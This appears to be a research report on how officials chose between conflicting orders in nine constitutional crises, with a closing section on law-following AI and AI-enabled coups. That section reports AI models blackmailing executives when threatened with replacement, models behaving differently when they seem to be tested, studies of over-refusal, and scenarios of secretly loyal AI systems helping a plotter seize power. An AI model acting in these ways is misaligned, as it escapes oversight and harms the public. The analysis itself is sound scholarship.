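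This test protects people who were honestly confused. Awkwardly, it may also protect an officer who doesn't ask what an order is for, since asking could teach him enough to make him guilty. Mok did not have to ask, because the officials came to him.

The courts were stricter with the Security Service's leaders. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the trial judges found that Park and Kim Seong-hoon knew that blocking the warrant was illegal and made no serious effort to avoid doing it. Asia Today's *‘윤석열 체포방해’ 박종준 前 경호처장, 1심 징역 4년 법정구속* adds that Park should have refused even if Yoon gave the order himself. The Korea Times' *Appellate court reduces ex-PSS chief's sentence to 3 years* (2026) reports that the appeal court cut Park's sentence from four years to three, partly because it saw his resignation as accepting responsibility for the confusion. But he resigned without telling the guards to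 let the investigators in, and he left the decision to a deputy who kept resisting.

The ministers' responsibility has been harder to settle. Yoon told a few ministers of his plan on 3 December and then called in others to make a quorum for a cabinet meeting. The Constitutional Court found that the ministers had no real chance to deliberate, and that Han and the ministers concerned did not countersign the declaration, although Article 82 requires it. Han had proposed calling the additional ministers, perhaps to slow Yoon down or to make the declaration look lawful.

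In January 2026 the trial court took the second view and sentenced Han to 23 years, eight more than the special counsel had requested, as JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* (2026) reports. The court held that he had a duty to stop Yoon. The judges relied on video from the presidential office to reject his claim that he had opposed martial law, according to The Financial News (2026). An appeal court held that some of his failures to act were not separate crimes and reduced the sentence to 15 years.

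On 19 November the Supreme Court ruled by nine votes to three that proposing the meeting did not prove that Han intended to help Yoon. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the court did not overturn the findings about Han's conduct after the declaration, including his discussion of cutting off water and electricity to critical media outlets. The governing Democratic Party called the ruling a "judicial insurrection". Han remains in detention while the appeal court reconsiders his case.

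### The duty of obedience

South Korea's State Public Officials Act required civil servants to obey their superiors' orders in the course of their duties and had no provision for unlawful orders. In November 2025 the government proposed replacing this duty of obedience with a duty to follow a superior's direction. Under the proposal, officials could state their disagreement and refuse an unlawful instruction. It is unclear whether the Assembly has passed the change.

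Judges have disagreed about what existing law requires of officials. Yoon had his aides draft guidance for foreign media that falsely said he had allowed lawmakers to vote. In January 2026 the trial court in the obstruction case acquitted him on that charge, reasoning that false information alone did not exempt presidential secretaries from carrying out an instruction. The appeal court reversed the acquittal in April. According to The Korea Herald, it said officials have a legal duty to act lawfully and in the public interest, so they need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions. The Supreme Court made Yoon's seven-year sentence final in July.

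The proposed wording would have helped the press aide, who could have known that the guidance was false. It would have helped a guard on 3 January less. He would have had a clear right to refuse an unlawful order, but Yoon was telling the Service that the warrant was the unlawful order.

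## What decided the officials' choices

The guards at Yoon Suk Yeol's residence blocked one warrant on 3 January 2025 and let investigators carry out another twelve days later. Their legal duty was the same on both days, so the law alone cannot explain why they acted differently. The table below compares the nine cases, with two rows each for Peru and South Korea because officials there faced two separate choices.

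| Case | Formal step | Conflicting orders | Legal text | What most officials did | Who prevailed | Later judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland 2016–2018 | Printing judgments | Tribunal: print; prime minister: withhold | Clear duty to print, unclear effect of an unprinted ruling | The publisher waited; some courts applied the rulings | The government | No known trial |
| Poland since 2023 | Admitting judges, running the Tribunal | Two claimed heads instructed the same staff | Unclear | Staff stayed at home; police followed the government | Korwin-Piotrowska held the building in December 2026 | Prosecutors charged two officials who had kept judges out |
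| Pakistan 2007 | Taking a new oath | Musharraf: swear; seven judges: do not | Clear, but courts had upheld earlier coups | 61 of 95 judges did not swear, many of them never asked; the army obeyed Musharraf | Musharraf, then the dismissed judges | Judges who swore faced proceedings; officers did not |
| Venezuela 2016–2017 | Paying and signing contracts | Tribunal: the Assembly's acts are void; Assembly: they stand | Clear on the budget, but the Tribunal had the final say | Obeyed the government | Maduro | The OAS criticised the rulings |
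| Venezuelan gold in London | Releasing the gold | Maduro's board: release; Guaidó's board: keep | Venezuelan law unclear, British recognition clear | The Bank of England waited | Guaidó's board in court, but nobody received the gold | Courts followed British recognition |
| Russia 1993 | Moving troops | Two presidents, two sets of ministers | Clear ban on dissolving parliament, unclear procedure for removal | The army stayed out, then some units attacked | Yeltsin | Amnesty |
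| Honduras 2009 | Delivering ballot boxes | President: deliver; courts: stop | Clear on the boxes and on exile | Refused, then exiled the president | Congress and the courts | A court cleared the commanders; a truth commission found a coup |
| Peru 2019 | Enforcing a dissolution | President: Congress is closed; Congress: he is suspended | Unclear | Supported the president | The president | Tribunal upheld him, 4–3 |
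| Peru 2022 | Enforcing a dissolution | President: Congress is closed; Congress: he is removed | Clear | Refused | Congress | President convicted, appeal pending |
| South Korea 2024 | Closing parliament | President: close it; Assembly: end martial law | Clear | Obeyed in part | The Assembly | Convictions, several under appeal |
| South Korea 2025 | Opening the residence | Judge: arrest Yoon; Yoon: block the warrant | Mostly clear | Blocked, then stood aside | The investigators | The Security Service's leaders convicted |

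In most of these cases, the armed officials ended up on the winning side. They may have been good at guessing the winner, but their support also helped decide who won.

### Obedience as a coordination problem

Political scientists have studied this circle among citizens and among soldiers. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats defending rights against a government as a coordination problem. A ruler who oversteps his powers will fail if everyone resists, but if only one group resists, he survives and that group suffers for it. Each group therefore wants to resist only if the others will. The ruler can make joint resistance harder by harming one group and sharing the gains with another. It is also harder because people often disagree about what counts as overstepping. In Weingast's model, limits on government last only if respecting them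 serves rulers' own interests. A constitution can help by marking in advance the point at which everybody will resist.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* applies similar reasoning to soldiers, using 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that a coup is closer to a game in which each soldier wants to do what the other soldiers are doing than to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the popular side wins. The plotters must convince the army that nearly all of it already supports them. One way to do so is to seize the main radio station, according to Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. The theory also helps explain why coups usually kill few people. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause.

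Controlling the broadcasts is not always enough. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that the Turkish plotters of 2016 took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk and still failed. She adds that a government's popularity may determine whether soldiers believe the plotters' message. Singh can answer that the message has to be convincing as well as widely heard, but this makes his theory harder to test, because any failure can then be blamed on an unconvincing message.

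### When to join and when to wait

A small example shows why officials wait. Suppose that an official gains 1 by siding with the eventual winner, loses 4 by siding with the loser, and gets 0 by waiting. If parliament's chance of winning is *p*, joining parliament is worth on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4.

The expected payoff from joining parliament is more than zero only if *p*, parliament's chance of winning, is above 0.8. By the same calculation, the official should join the president only if his chance is above 80 percent, which means parliament's is below 20 percent. Between 20 and 80 percent she does best to wait, even if she thinks parliament is three times as likely to win as the president.

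The figures are invented, but some such range exists for any official who would lose more by backing the loser than she would gain by backing the winner, provided that she loses nothing by waiting. If she loses 1 by waiting, she joins a side at 60 percent. If she loses more than 1.5, she never waits. Pervez Musharraf's oath penalized waiting, because a judge who stayed at home lost his post.

Suppose she gives parliament a 70 percent chance of winning, and it then votes on live television to remove the president. She thinks such a vote is three times as likely if parliament is going to win as if it is going to lose. The odds in parliament's favour rise from 7:3 to 21:3, or 87.5 percent, and she joins. A colleague who started at 50 percent reaches only 75 and keeps waiting. But he knows that everyone else saw the vote too, and once he sees people like her move, his own estimate may pass 80.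 (Copies of a machine with one decision rule would not differ in this way.) A private telephone call to one commander has much less effect, because it gives him no reason to think the others have changed their minds.

The vote in Seoul seems to have let soldiers predict what their colleagues would do. They began leaving the Assembly building soon afterwards, though martial law formally lasted another three and a half hours. In Peru in 2022, every unit learned from the commanders' joint statement what the rest would do. A court ruling can have the same effect if everyone hears of it, but an officer who believed in the order of Pakistan's seven judges could not assume that his colleagues knew it existed.

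### Four explanations

This account explains why officials wait and then move together, but it does not predict which side they will join. One possible answer is that they follow the law when it is clear. That fits Peru in 2022 well, where Pedro Castillo clearly had not met the condition for dissolving Congress, and the commanders cited that condition when they refused to support him. It does not fit Russia in 1993, where the constitution barred Boris Yeltsin from dissolving parliament just as clearly, yet the generals do not seem to have relied on it. A clear text probably matters most when officers expect their colleagues to act on it. In Lima, ministers were resigning within the hour, while in Moscow the ministers who commanded the army and police stayed with Yeltsin.

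Control of force and pay explains Venezuelan officials' choices better than the constitution does. Nicolás Maduro kept the army and the treasury, and no treasury official is publicly known to have refused a payment. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) found a similar pattern in nine self-coups (attempts by a sitting leader to take powers the constitution denies) in countries that were at least minimally democratic. The successful ones had military support, and all the failures except one in El Salvador lacked it.

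South Korea in 2024 is a counterexample, because Yoon had police at the legislature's gates and special forces inside the building, and he still lost to 190 legislators. It is also not always clear that the army decides the result. In Ecuador in 2005, according to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, the president tried to remove the whole high court, congress voted to depose him, and the military withdrew its support only when he refused to leave. The generals may have brought him down, or they may have withdrawn their support because they saw that he had already lost.

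Fear of punishment could explain why the guards at Yoon's residence stood aside, since investigators had warned them individually that they could lose their jobs and pensions. It does not explain the choice of the Pakistani judges who declined the oath, because judges had lost their seats for earlier refusals. The coordination account does not explain Zafar Ahmad Khan Sherwani's choice either, because he was ready to refuse alone.

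Punishment is also hard to predict. Pakistan's courts pursued judges who had taken the oath but not the officers who had detained other judges. In Warsaw, prosecutors charged two administrators before they could charge the Tribunal president whose policy the two had carried out.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's order to troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge is the best evidence for professional duty as a motive, if his testimony is accurate. But professional duty can also lead officers to obey. In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal (2024) argues that relatively weak, apolitical armies tend to help presidents seize power because they have learned to obey civilians. When Tunisia's president closed parliament in 2021, the army enforced his order. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling it unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". Grewal also mentions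 self-interest, since the long-neglected army had just received promotions and a cabinet seat. More politicised armies refused their presidents in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001 and Brazil in 2022.

South Korea fits Grewal's pattern badly. The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025) found that Yoon had put loyalists, including alumni of his high school, in key security posts, and that they supported his attempt. The effect of politicisation may depend on whose politics are involved. An army with its own power can risk refusing a president, but commanders who owe him their posts have less reason to.

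Grewal recommends giving defence ministries independent legal advice and letting officers refer doubtful orders to a court. South Korean officials had legal advice, and it restrained the officer sent for the election servers but not the chiefs of the Presidential Security Service.

### Disputed courts, lasting harm and delay

Referring an order to a court helps only if both sides accept its judges. South Korea nearly lacked such a court. When the Assembly impeached Yoon, three of the Constitutional Court's nine seats were empty, and removing a president takes six votes, so any one of the remaining six judges could have kept him in office. According to GIGA, the acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the seats, which led to his own impeachment, and his successor appointed two of the three nominees. Eight judges then removed Yoon unanimously, and his party said that it "humbly" accepted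 the ruling. This made it easier for officials to treat the matter as closed.

In Poland, Pakistan and Venezuela, each side disputed the appointment or independence of some judges, so a ruling mostly persuaded people who already trusted the court. The Supreme Court ruling of November 2026, for example, did not change what the police outside Poland's Tribunal did. Officials in such a country can't expect the other side's officials to accept the same decision, so they lose their most useful reason for acting together.

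An official who cannot tell which claimant is right can still ask which mistake would be easier to correct. Officials could have held the Honduran poll later or refunded a Polish tax, but nobody could reverse the shelling of the Russian parliament. The worked example leaves out whether a mistake can be corrected, because it counts only what the official may gain or lose. A soldier may be safest carrying out an order that does permanent harm to someone else. The banker holding disputed gold is unusual because she would have to pay for the mistake herself. Bankers were also the most consistent in refusing to act.

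Waiting, however, can let one side win. In 2016 the Polish government only needed the Tribunal's judgments to stay unprinted, so it did not have to persuade any official that it was more than 80 percent likely to win. The Tribunal needed somebody to take the risk of printing them. The side that benefits from waiting can also change, as it did with the Russian army's neutrality.

The effect of doing nothing also changed for the guards in Seoul. While they were blocking the road, the investigators needed them to move aside. Once most of them were indoors or on leave, guards who did nothing no longer blocked the investigators.

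### Written orders and what they cover

A signed order lets a subordinate blame his superior afterwards, which would explain why the Russian defence minister Pavel Grachev demanded one. In the example, if the signature cuts the subordinate's loss from 4 to 2, he will act once his side's chance of winning passes 67 percent, rather than 80. A leader in a hurry therefore has reason to sign, but his signature is also evidence against him. That may explain why Grachev, on his own account, never received a written order, and why South Korea's defence minister gave his commanders only hints. No soldier in the nine cases had protection as strong as the American certificate gives a bank.

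Several officials, courts and governments that did have a written order or ruling went beyond it. The Honduran commanders used a warrant for Manuel Zelaya's arrest to fly him out of the country. Venezuela's Tribunal began with an injunction about four deputies and ended by voiding everything the Assembly did. Donald Tusk's government applied a European ruling about one panel of the Polish Tribunal to the whole court. In each case, part of what they did had a legal basis, which made the rest easier to present as lawful. An officer can guard against this by asking whether the document covers the particular act he is considering.

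### The limits of nine cases

This report covers only nine conflicts that became crises, so it cannot show how often officials settle such conflicts quietly. The cases are also little help in weighing the four explanations against each other. In Peru, for example, the president with the better legal argument was also the more popular one. Much of the evidence about motives comes from memoirs or trial testimony by people who had reasons to present themselves well.

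Larger datasets help less than their size suggests. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 1,161 coup events since 1945: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The political scientists Powell and Thyne maintain another well-known list, but they count only attempts to unseat the sitting executive, and only Honduras among the nine cases clearly fits that definition.

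Counts of self-coups are more relevant, but they disagree. Pion-Berlin and colleagues identified 31 under all types of government, and only four of the nine in democracies succeeded. John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times soon after Yoon declared martial law, counted 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and found that more than four in five succeeded. An officer who wanted to know how often such attempts succeed could therefore find a rate of 44 percent or over 80 percent. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since Chin and Wright also include attacks on opposition parties and interference with elections. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with his own research, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, and reported large discrepancies among his sources.

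Two studies of Latin America look more directly at conflicts between branches of government. Helmke (2010), in *The Origins of Institutional Crises in Latin America*, collected such crises in 18 countries between 1985 and 2008. Pérez-Liñán, in *Democratization and Constitutional Crises in Presidential Regimes*, examined 27 episodes between 1950 and 2000 in which a president closed the legislature or the legislature removed the president. He argues that democratisation weakened presidents in these contests, partly by making military intervention less likely. *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups*, in which Grewal compares how armies behaved across countries, may use the most relevant data. But it deals with soldiers, while in Poland and Venezuela the formal steps were the job of printers and paymasters.

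Studying only crises probably makes the law look weaker than it is. A president who expects the army to refuse a plainly illegal order has good reason not to give it, and if the order is never given, there is no crisis to study. Where the legal text was clear in the nine cases, a leader had usually already decided to defy it.

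## Proposals and evidence on AI systems that serve governments

The officers who stalled in Seoul and the judges who refused to take Pervez Musharraf's oath decided for themselves, some within minutes. The most developed proposal for AI systems in such jobs is that they should obey the law first and their principal second.

### What a law-following agent would refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) considers future AI agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It contrasts two designs that both serve a principal. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that benefits the principal, while a law-following agent refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Because language models can already read statutes and judgments, the article proposes training agents to look up the law, reason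 about it and consult human lawyers in hard cases, rather than having engineers translate statutes into code, as earlier scholars assumed would be necessary.

They are unsure exactly which laws should bind an agent. They give priority to core constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, and think jaywalking laws matter much less. They also accept that an agent may sometimes have to risk breaking the law, because it is often hard to predict how a law applies.

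O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government work, because the usual penalties are weakest there. In their example, a prisoner will lose his sight without daily medicine, and a warden forges a doctor's note to withhold it because the prisoner was rude to a guard. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a "person" under the civil rights statute, the medical staff acted in good faith, and the state is immune. An AI system also does not fear prison. They suggest that Congress should fund government AI agents only if tests show that the agents follow the law.

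The forged note would be illegal whoever ran the prison. A law-following agent should refuse such orders even when two authorities claim power, and that alone would be a considerable protection. Orders to print a page or release money are harder to judge because they are legal only if the right person gives them.

### Predicting a court that is itself in dispute

An AI agent that is unsure of the law could rely on its own reading. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and unsettle the legal order by acting on it. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. In making that prediction, the agent would have to ignore its own power to bribe a judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon. American federal judges already make similar predictions when they apply state law, and they are not allowed to take into account that a particular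 state judge is easy to bribe.

They acknowledge that prediction has limits. Many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. A single trial judge might also change the behaviour of every government agent in the country at once, so they suggest giving such cases to panels of randomly chosen judges.

A deeper problem is their reason for preferring law to ethics as a constraint on AI. They write that law has "established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes" about what it means, a claim that O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. This is true of an ordinary tax appeal, but in Poland, Pakistan and Venezuela those processes were themselves in dispute. Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled against Musharraf's oath, then for it, then against it again, as the judges on the bench changed. An AI agent could have predicted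 all three rulings correctly and still not known which judges had the right to sit.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, considered a variation in which an agent could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. The agent would then not help with a coup merely because the judges supported one. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that good faith is hard to define. Good faith is also what the two sides in Caracas disagreed about. An agent using this test would need its own opinion of the judges, even though prediction was meant to avoid relying on the agent's opinions.

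### The letter of the law and its purpose

More than forty scholars attended the workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. One question they left open was whether an agent should follow a law's wording (textualism) or its aim (purposivism). The choice could have mattered at Yoon Suk Yeol's gate, because the investigators' claim to jurisdiction was weaker on a literal reading of their statute. Human judges who disagree about method can outvote one another, but a government that installed one system everywhere would be choosing a single method for every office.

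The participants also discussed why a correct prediction is not enough. When an agent refuses someone, that person needs reasons they can challenge. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, judges' opinions are an imperfect source for learning such reasons because judges often leave out part of the reasoning behind a decision.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an AI agent runs into trouble whether it follows the letter of the law or the spirit. If it follows the letter, it may find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. To follow the spirit, it has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the contested values that law was supposed to replace. This second point is somewhat overstated, because lawyers can argue about a statute's purpose from its history and its other provisions. Such an argument is easier to check than a free moral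 judgement, although checking it requires somebody whose verdict both sides accept.

Hernandez Delgado's other objection is that an agent might show only "performative compliance", behaving lawfully under test and differently afterwards. The paper cites two experiments from 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed 16 models in simulated companies where they either faced a conflict with their operator's goals or were threatened with replacement. Every major model sometimes did something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive, and explicit prohibitions reduced this only partly. In the other experiment, five of 25 models responded to harmful requests in measurably different ways depending on whether they appeared to be under test or in real use.

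These models are now old, and the simulated companies were artificial. O'Keefe and colleagues had already conceded that current training methods cannot guarantee an agent that follows the law. The finding is still a problem for a plan that depends on testing agents before a government uses them, because tests are likely to omit rare situations such as a constitutional crisis.

### Officials a leader could do without

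Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of what happens if governments install obedient systems instead. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse orders. Sufficiently capable AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people, and that person could then seize power without persuading anybody else. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or secretly loyal to an executive of the company that built them. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could also use it for planning, weapons development or hacking. These scenarios assume AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper came out in April 2025.

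In one scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's account of coups, in which plotters must convince soldiers that the rest of the army has already joined. But plotters would not have to do this with an army of identical machines. The commander of such an army would also know what his forces would do, which Moscow's generals did not know in 1993.

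Human refusal is a less reliable protection than this argument may suggest, since Pakistan's army and Venezuela's treasury obeyed. But a leader who depends on people must consider that they might refuse, and a few refusals can be enough.

Having machines stay out of disputes they cannot resolve is a natural safeguard, but it could let a plotter win. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military systems in an ambiguous constitutional crisis could follow their best interpretation of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers. Davidson told AXRP that leaving it to humans is dangerous because, if 10 percent of the systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in any chaotic crisis, the 10 percent would win.

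Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and say the answer is not obvious. To limit the damage, they recommend that governments buy military systems from several suppliers and that nobody direct enough of them to stage a coup alone. Davidson also suggested that one company's system might operate a robot while another's could shut it down. That would make an attack harder, but if the two systems supported different claimants, the robot would stand still, which may be all one claimant needs.

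Forethought's later post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 and says they probably prevented a greater catastrophe. In fact, some of the stalling came from officers below them. The post supports research on law-following AI and proposes a smaller requirement, that government systems should not help to undermine the constitutional order. It concedes that assessing this "is challenging in its own right". In Warsaw in 2026, for example, each claimant to the Constitutional Tribunal accused the other of undermining that order.

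The post also recommends logging everything that government AI does and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. The logs could be better evidence than the conflicting memoirs of Boris Yeltsin and Pavel Grachev. Reports to a committee would be less useful during a crisis if the president had just dissolved the legislature it belonged to.

### Illegal acts that turn out well

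Filan raised a different worry with Davidson, that a country can be too stable. The United States began when part of the British Empire broke away illegally, and machines loyal to the law would presumably have stopped it. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following might lock in too much, and said he had given little thought to how much good had come from breaking the law.

He also pointed out that a government cannot avoid the choice. Suppose California declared independence illegally, with wide support elsewhere in the country. An automated army would either support one side or stay out, and its designers would have decided which, perhaps without noticing. Davidson wondered whether systems in such a crisis should simply be wise and weigh what is best for the broad future. This would allow for a justified rebellion, but nobody could predict what the army would do. A widely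 used model that misjudged the country's future could also commit every unit, rather than the single unit a colonel commands.

### The case against a vendor's veto

Many people would object to the whole approach, arguing that an elected government should decide what is lawful and that a company selling it software should not build in a veto. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such power over a company's engineers. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Department of Justice. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require agents that would sometimes reject such an interpretation. Wrong refusals can also be dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that an autonomous weapon that mistakenly declined to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying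 on it. A company whose model ran every ministry would also control more formal steps than any printer or paymaster did in the nine cases.

This objection was central to a dispute in early 2026. The US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. According to Forethought, the conflict brought both subjects to Congress's attention. Nobody disputed who ran the department, however, so the two sides never had to settle in the contract whose view of "lawful" would count if two people claimed to run it.

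The funding condition that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose partly answers the objection, because elected legislators would impose the limits. It is a weaker answer when the legislature is one of the rival claimants. The objection is also weaker in that case, because it depends on there being one elected government to obey. In Moscow in 1993, voters had elected both Yeltsin and the deputies whose parliament he dissolved.

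### What developers have written about legitimate power

Anthropic addressed seizures of power in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge whether someone's power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether they gain it by a fair process, whether it remains subject to checks such as elections and courts, and whether they act openly. The constitution does not fully cover models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses.

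These tests would help detect a secret plot more easily than they would help resolve a public dispute like the one between Guaidó and Maduro, who both acted openly and accused each other of escaping constitutional limits. Anthropic also tells Claude to withdraw its help and become passive if its own chain of authority is compromised, for example if someone steals the model. That response is sensible for a stolen model, but in a ministry with two rival ministers, an AI that responded the same way would stop helping and wait.

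OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, relies more on rank. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. OpenAI rules out uses such as mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic processes, and it instructs models not to appoint themselves enforcers of the law. This ranking resolves conflicts between a developer and a user, but if two people each claimed to head the agency that had bought the product, the model would in practice follow whoever controlled the developer's account.

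### Experiments with unlawful orders and illegitimate rules

The clearest figures on unlawful requests come from a 2025 experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado of the Luxembourg Tech School, which Hernandez Delgado summarises. They gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war, such as by targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave reasons most often, in 80 percent of cases. However, the requests were openly illegal and lacked the misleading context a real commander might supply. Targeting civilians is also unlawful no matter who orders it.

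*Blind Refusal* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which users want help evading rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview generated the cases and ChatGPT 5.4 judged the answers, with human review. According to the paper's subtitle, language models refuse to help. If models behaved this way in a government office, they would favour whoever was issuing the rules. A clerk who thought a judge's dismissal was void, and so wanted to keep the judge on the payroll, might get no help from her software.

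None of these experiments gave a model conflicting orders from two people who claimed the same office. Researchers could test this directly by keeping the order and the constitution the same and swapping the claimants' names and parties. A model whose answer changed with the names would not be following the law. In a second version, researchers could tell the model what other officials had already done, since that influenced many of the human officials.

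## How an automated administration would have decided

Nobody has yet put AI systems in charge of a government during such a crisis, so the answers below are inferences from the documented facts of the nine cases.

Suppose that software had controlled the formal step in each case, so that it printed the judgment, made the payment or opened the gate without a human stepping in. Its choice between two conflicting orders would depend on its decision rule, and six such rules seem plausible:

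- Credentials rule: carry out any order that arrives with a valid login, password or electronic signature.
- Journal rule: apply only what the official journal contains.
- Latest-order rule: obey the highest court's most recent order.
- Text rule: apply the constitution as the system itself reads it.
- Prediction rule: do what the court that finally decides the matter will probably hold.
- Inaction rule: take no irreversible step until somebody has settled the dispute.

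The table shows which side each rule would have favoured. Two assumptions fill gaps in the record: that the executive's logins kept working after the crisis began, and that the executive printed its own acts in the official journal. A well-informed lawyer could have made these predictions at the time.

| Case and step | Credentials | Journal | Latest order | Text | Prediction | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
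| Poland 2016: print the judgment | Government | Government | Tribunal | Tribunal | Tribunal | Government |
| Poland 2026: pay the Tribunal's bills | Differs between systems | No answer | Depends which court is highest | Depends who is a judge | No answer | Neither |
| Pakistan 2007: strike off judges who have not sworn | Musharraf | Musharraf | The judges, then Musharraf | The judges | Musharraf, on past rulings | The judges |
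| Venezuela 2017: pay under a budget made by decree | Maduro | Maduro | Maduro | Assembly | Maduro | Assembly |
| Gold in London: release it to Maduro's board | Maduro | No answer | Guaidó | Unclear | Guaidó | Guaidó |
| Russia 1993: treat parliament as dissolved | Yeltsin | Yeltsin | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament |
| Honduras 2009: deliver the ballot boxes | Zelaya | Zelaya | Courts | Unclear | Courts | Courts |
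| Peru 2019: close Congress | Vizcarra | Vizcarra | No order | Congress | Too close to call | Congress |
| Peru 2022: close Congress | Castillo | Congress | No order | Congress | Congress | Congress |
| South Korea 2024: close the Assembly | Yoon | Yoon | No order | Assembly | Assembly | Unclear |
| South Korea 2025: open the residence | Yoon | No answer | Investigators | Probably the investigators | Investigators | Yoon |

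In every row, the answer depends on the rule, so whoever chose the rule would largely have chosen the winner. That person would at least have chosen without knowing who the claimants would be, which none of the human officials could do. But a government can change the rule when it sees a dispute coming, as Poland's majority did with the Tribunal's quorum in 2015.

### Passwords, passes and signing keys

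Most office software already follows the credentials rule, which gives the most worrying results in the table. Manuel Zelaya, Pedro Castillo and Yoon Suk Yeol failed partly because people refused their orders or stalled. Software following this rule would have carried out all three presidents' orders, because they still had access when they issued them.

A rival without access can also try to seize it. On 30 October 2026, a machine that took instructions from the Polish Tribunal's website would have switched to following Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, while one that took them from the Tribunal's X account would have kept following Bogdan Święczkowski. The website was down for a time, according to Interia's *„Dopuszczają się zamachu stanu”. Dotychczasowe władze TK komentują zajścia w Trybunale*.

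Interia's *„Zdradziła minimum jedna osoba”. Święczkowski zapowiada konsekwencje* summarises a later interview in which Święczkowski said everything indicated that the person in charge of IT and administration had betrayed him. He alleged that this person had helped to deactivate judges' passes and take over the website. He had an obvious interest in blaming a traitor and did not claim to be certain. If he is right, an administrator decided which judges could open the doors before any court had looked at the suspension.

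Good timing also helps under the credentials rule. Korwin-Piotrowska issued her order on a Friday afternoon, when Święczkowski was outside Warsaw and President Karol Nawrocki was leaving the country. Rzeczpospolita's *Kulisy wydarzeń w TK* (2026) reports her explanation that the social costs would be lowest then. She may well be right, but a password change is also harder to reverse at that hour, because the people who could reverse it have gone home.

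Poland's electronic journals have been legally binding since 2012, according to the Publications Office of the EU, so by 2016 "printing" a judgment meant publishing a file. Under the technical rules, the body that issues an act signs the file with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one. The signature proves where the file came from, but a department in the Government Legislation Centre, the prime minister's publisher, is responsible for putting the file in the journal.

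Software could remove that second step by publishing any file that carried the Tribunal's valid signature. This would have ended the dispute of 2016 in the Tribunal's favour, as Belgium's automatic publication would have. The same software would have failed in the Polish crisis of November 2026, because it would have depended on first settling whether the Tribunal's signature belonged to Korwin-Piotrowska or to Święczkowski.

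Electronic signatures also depend on the companies that certify them. Kancelaria Sejmu's *Ustawa o usługach zaufania oraz identyfikacji elektronicznej* (2016), the text of the Polish statute on trust services, covers the suspension of certificates for electronic signatures and seals. If two people claimed to head a constitutional court, one could ask the provider to suspend the other's certificate, and a support employee there would then have to decide which of them ran the court.

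### Journals and court orders

The journal rule is circular in Poland in 2016. The system would not have found the Tribunal's judgment in the Journal of Laws, because it had not printed it, and would have concluded that there was no judgment to print. It would also have accepted the government's excuse, because the Act that required thirteen judges was in the journal. It would have begun to apply the judgment in June 2018, too late for it to matter.

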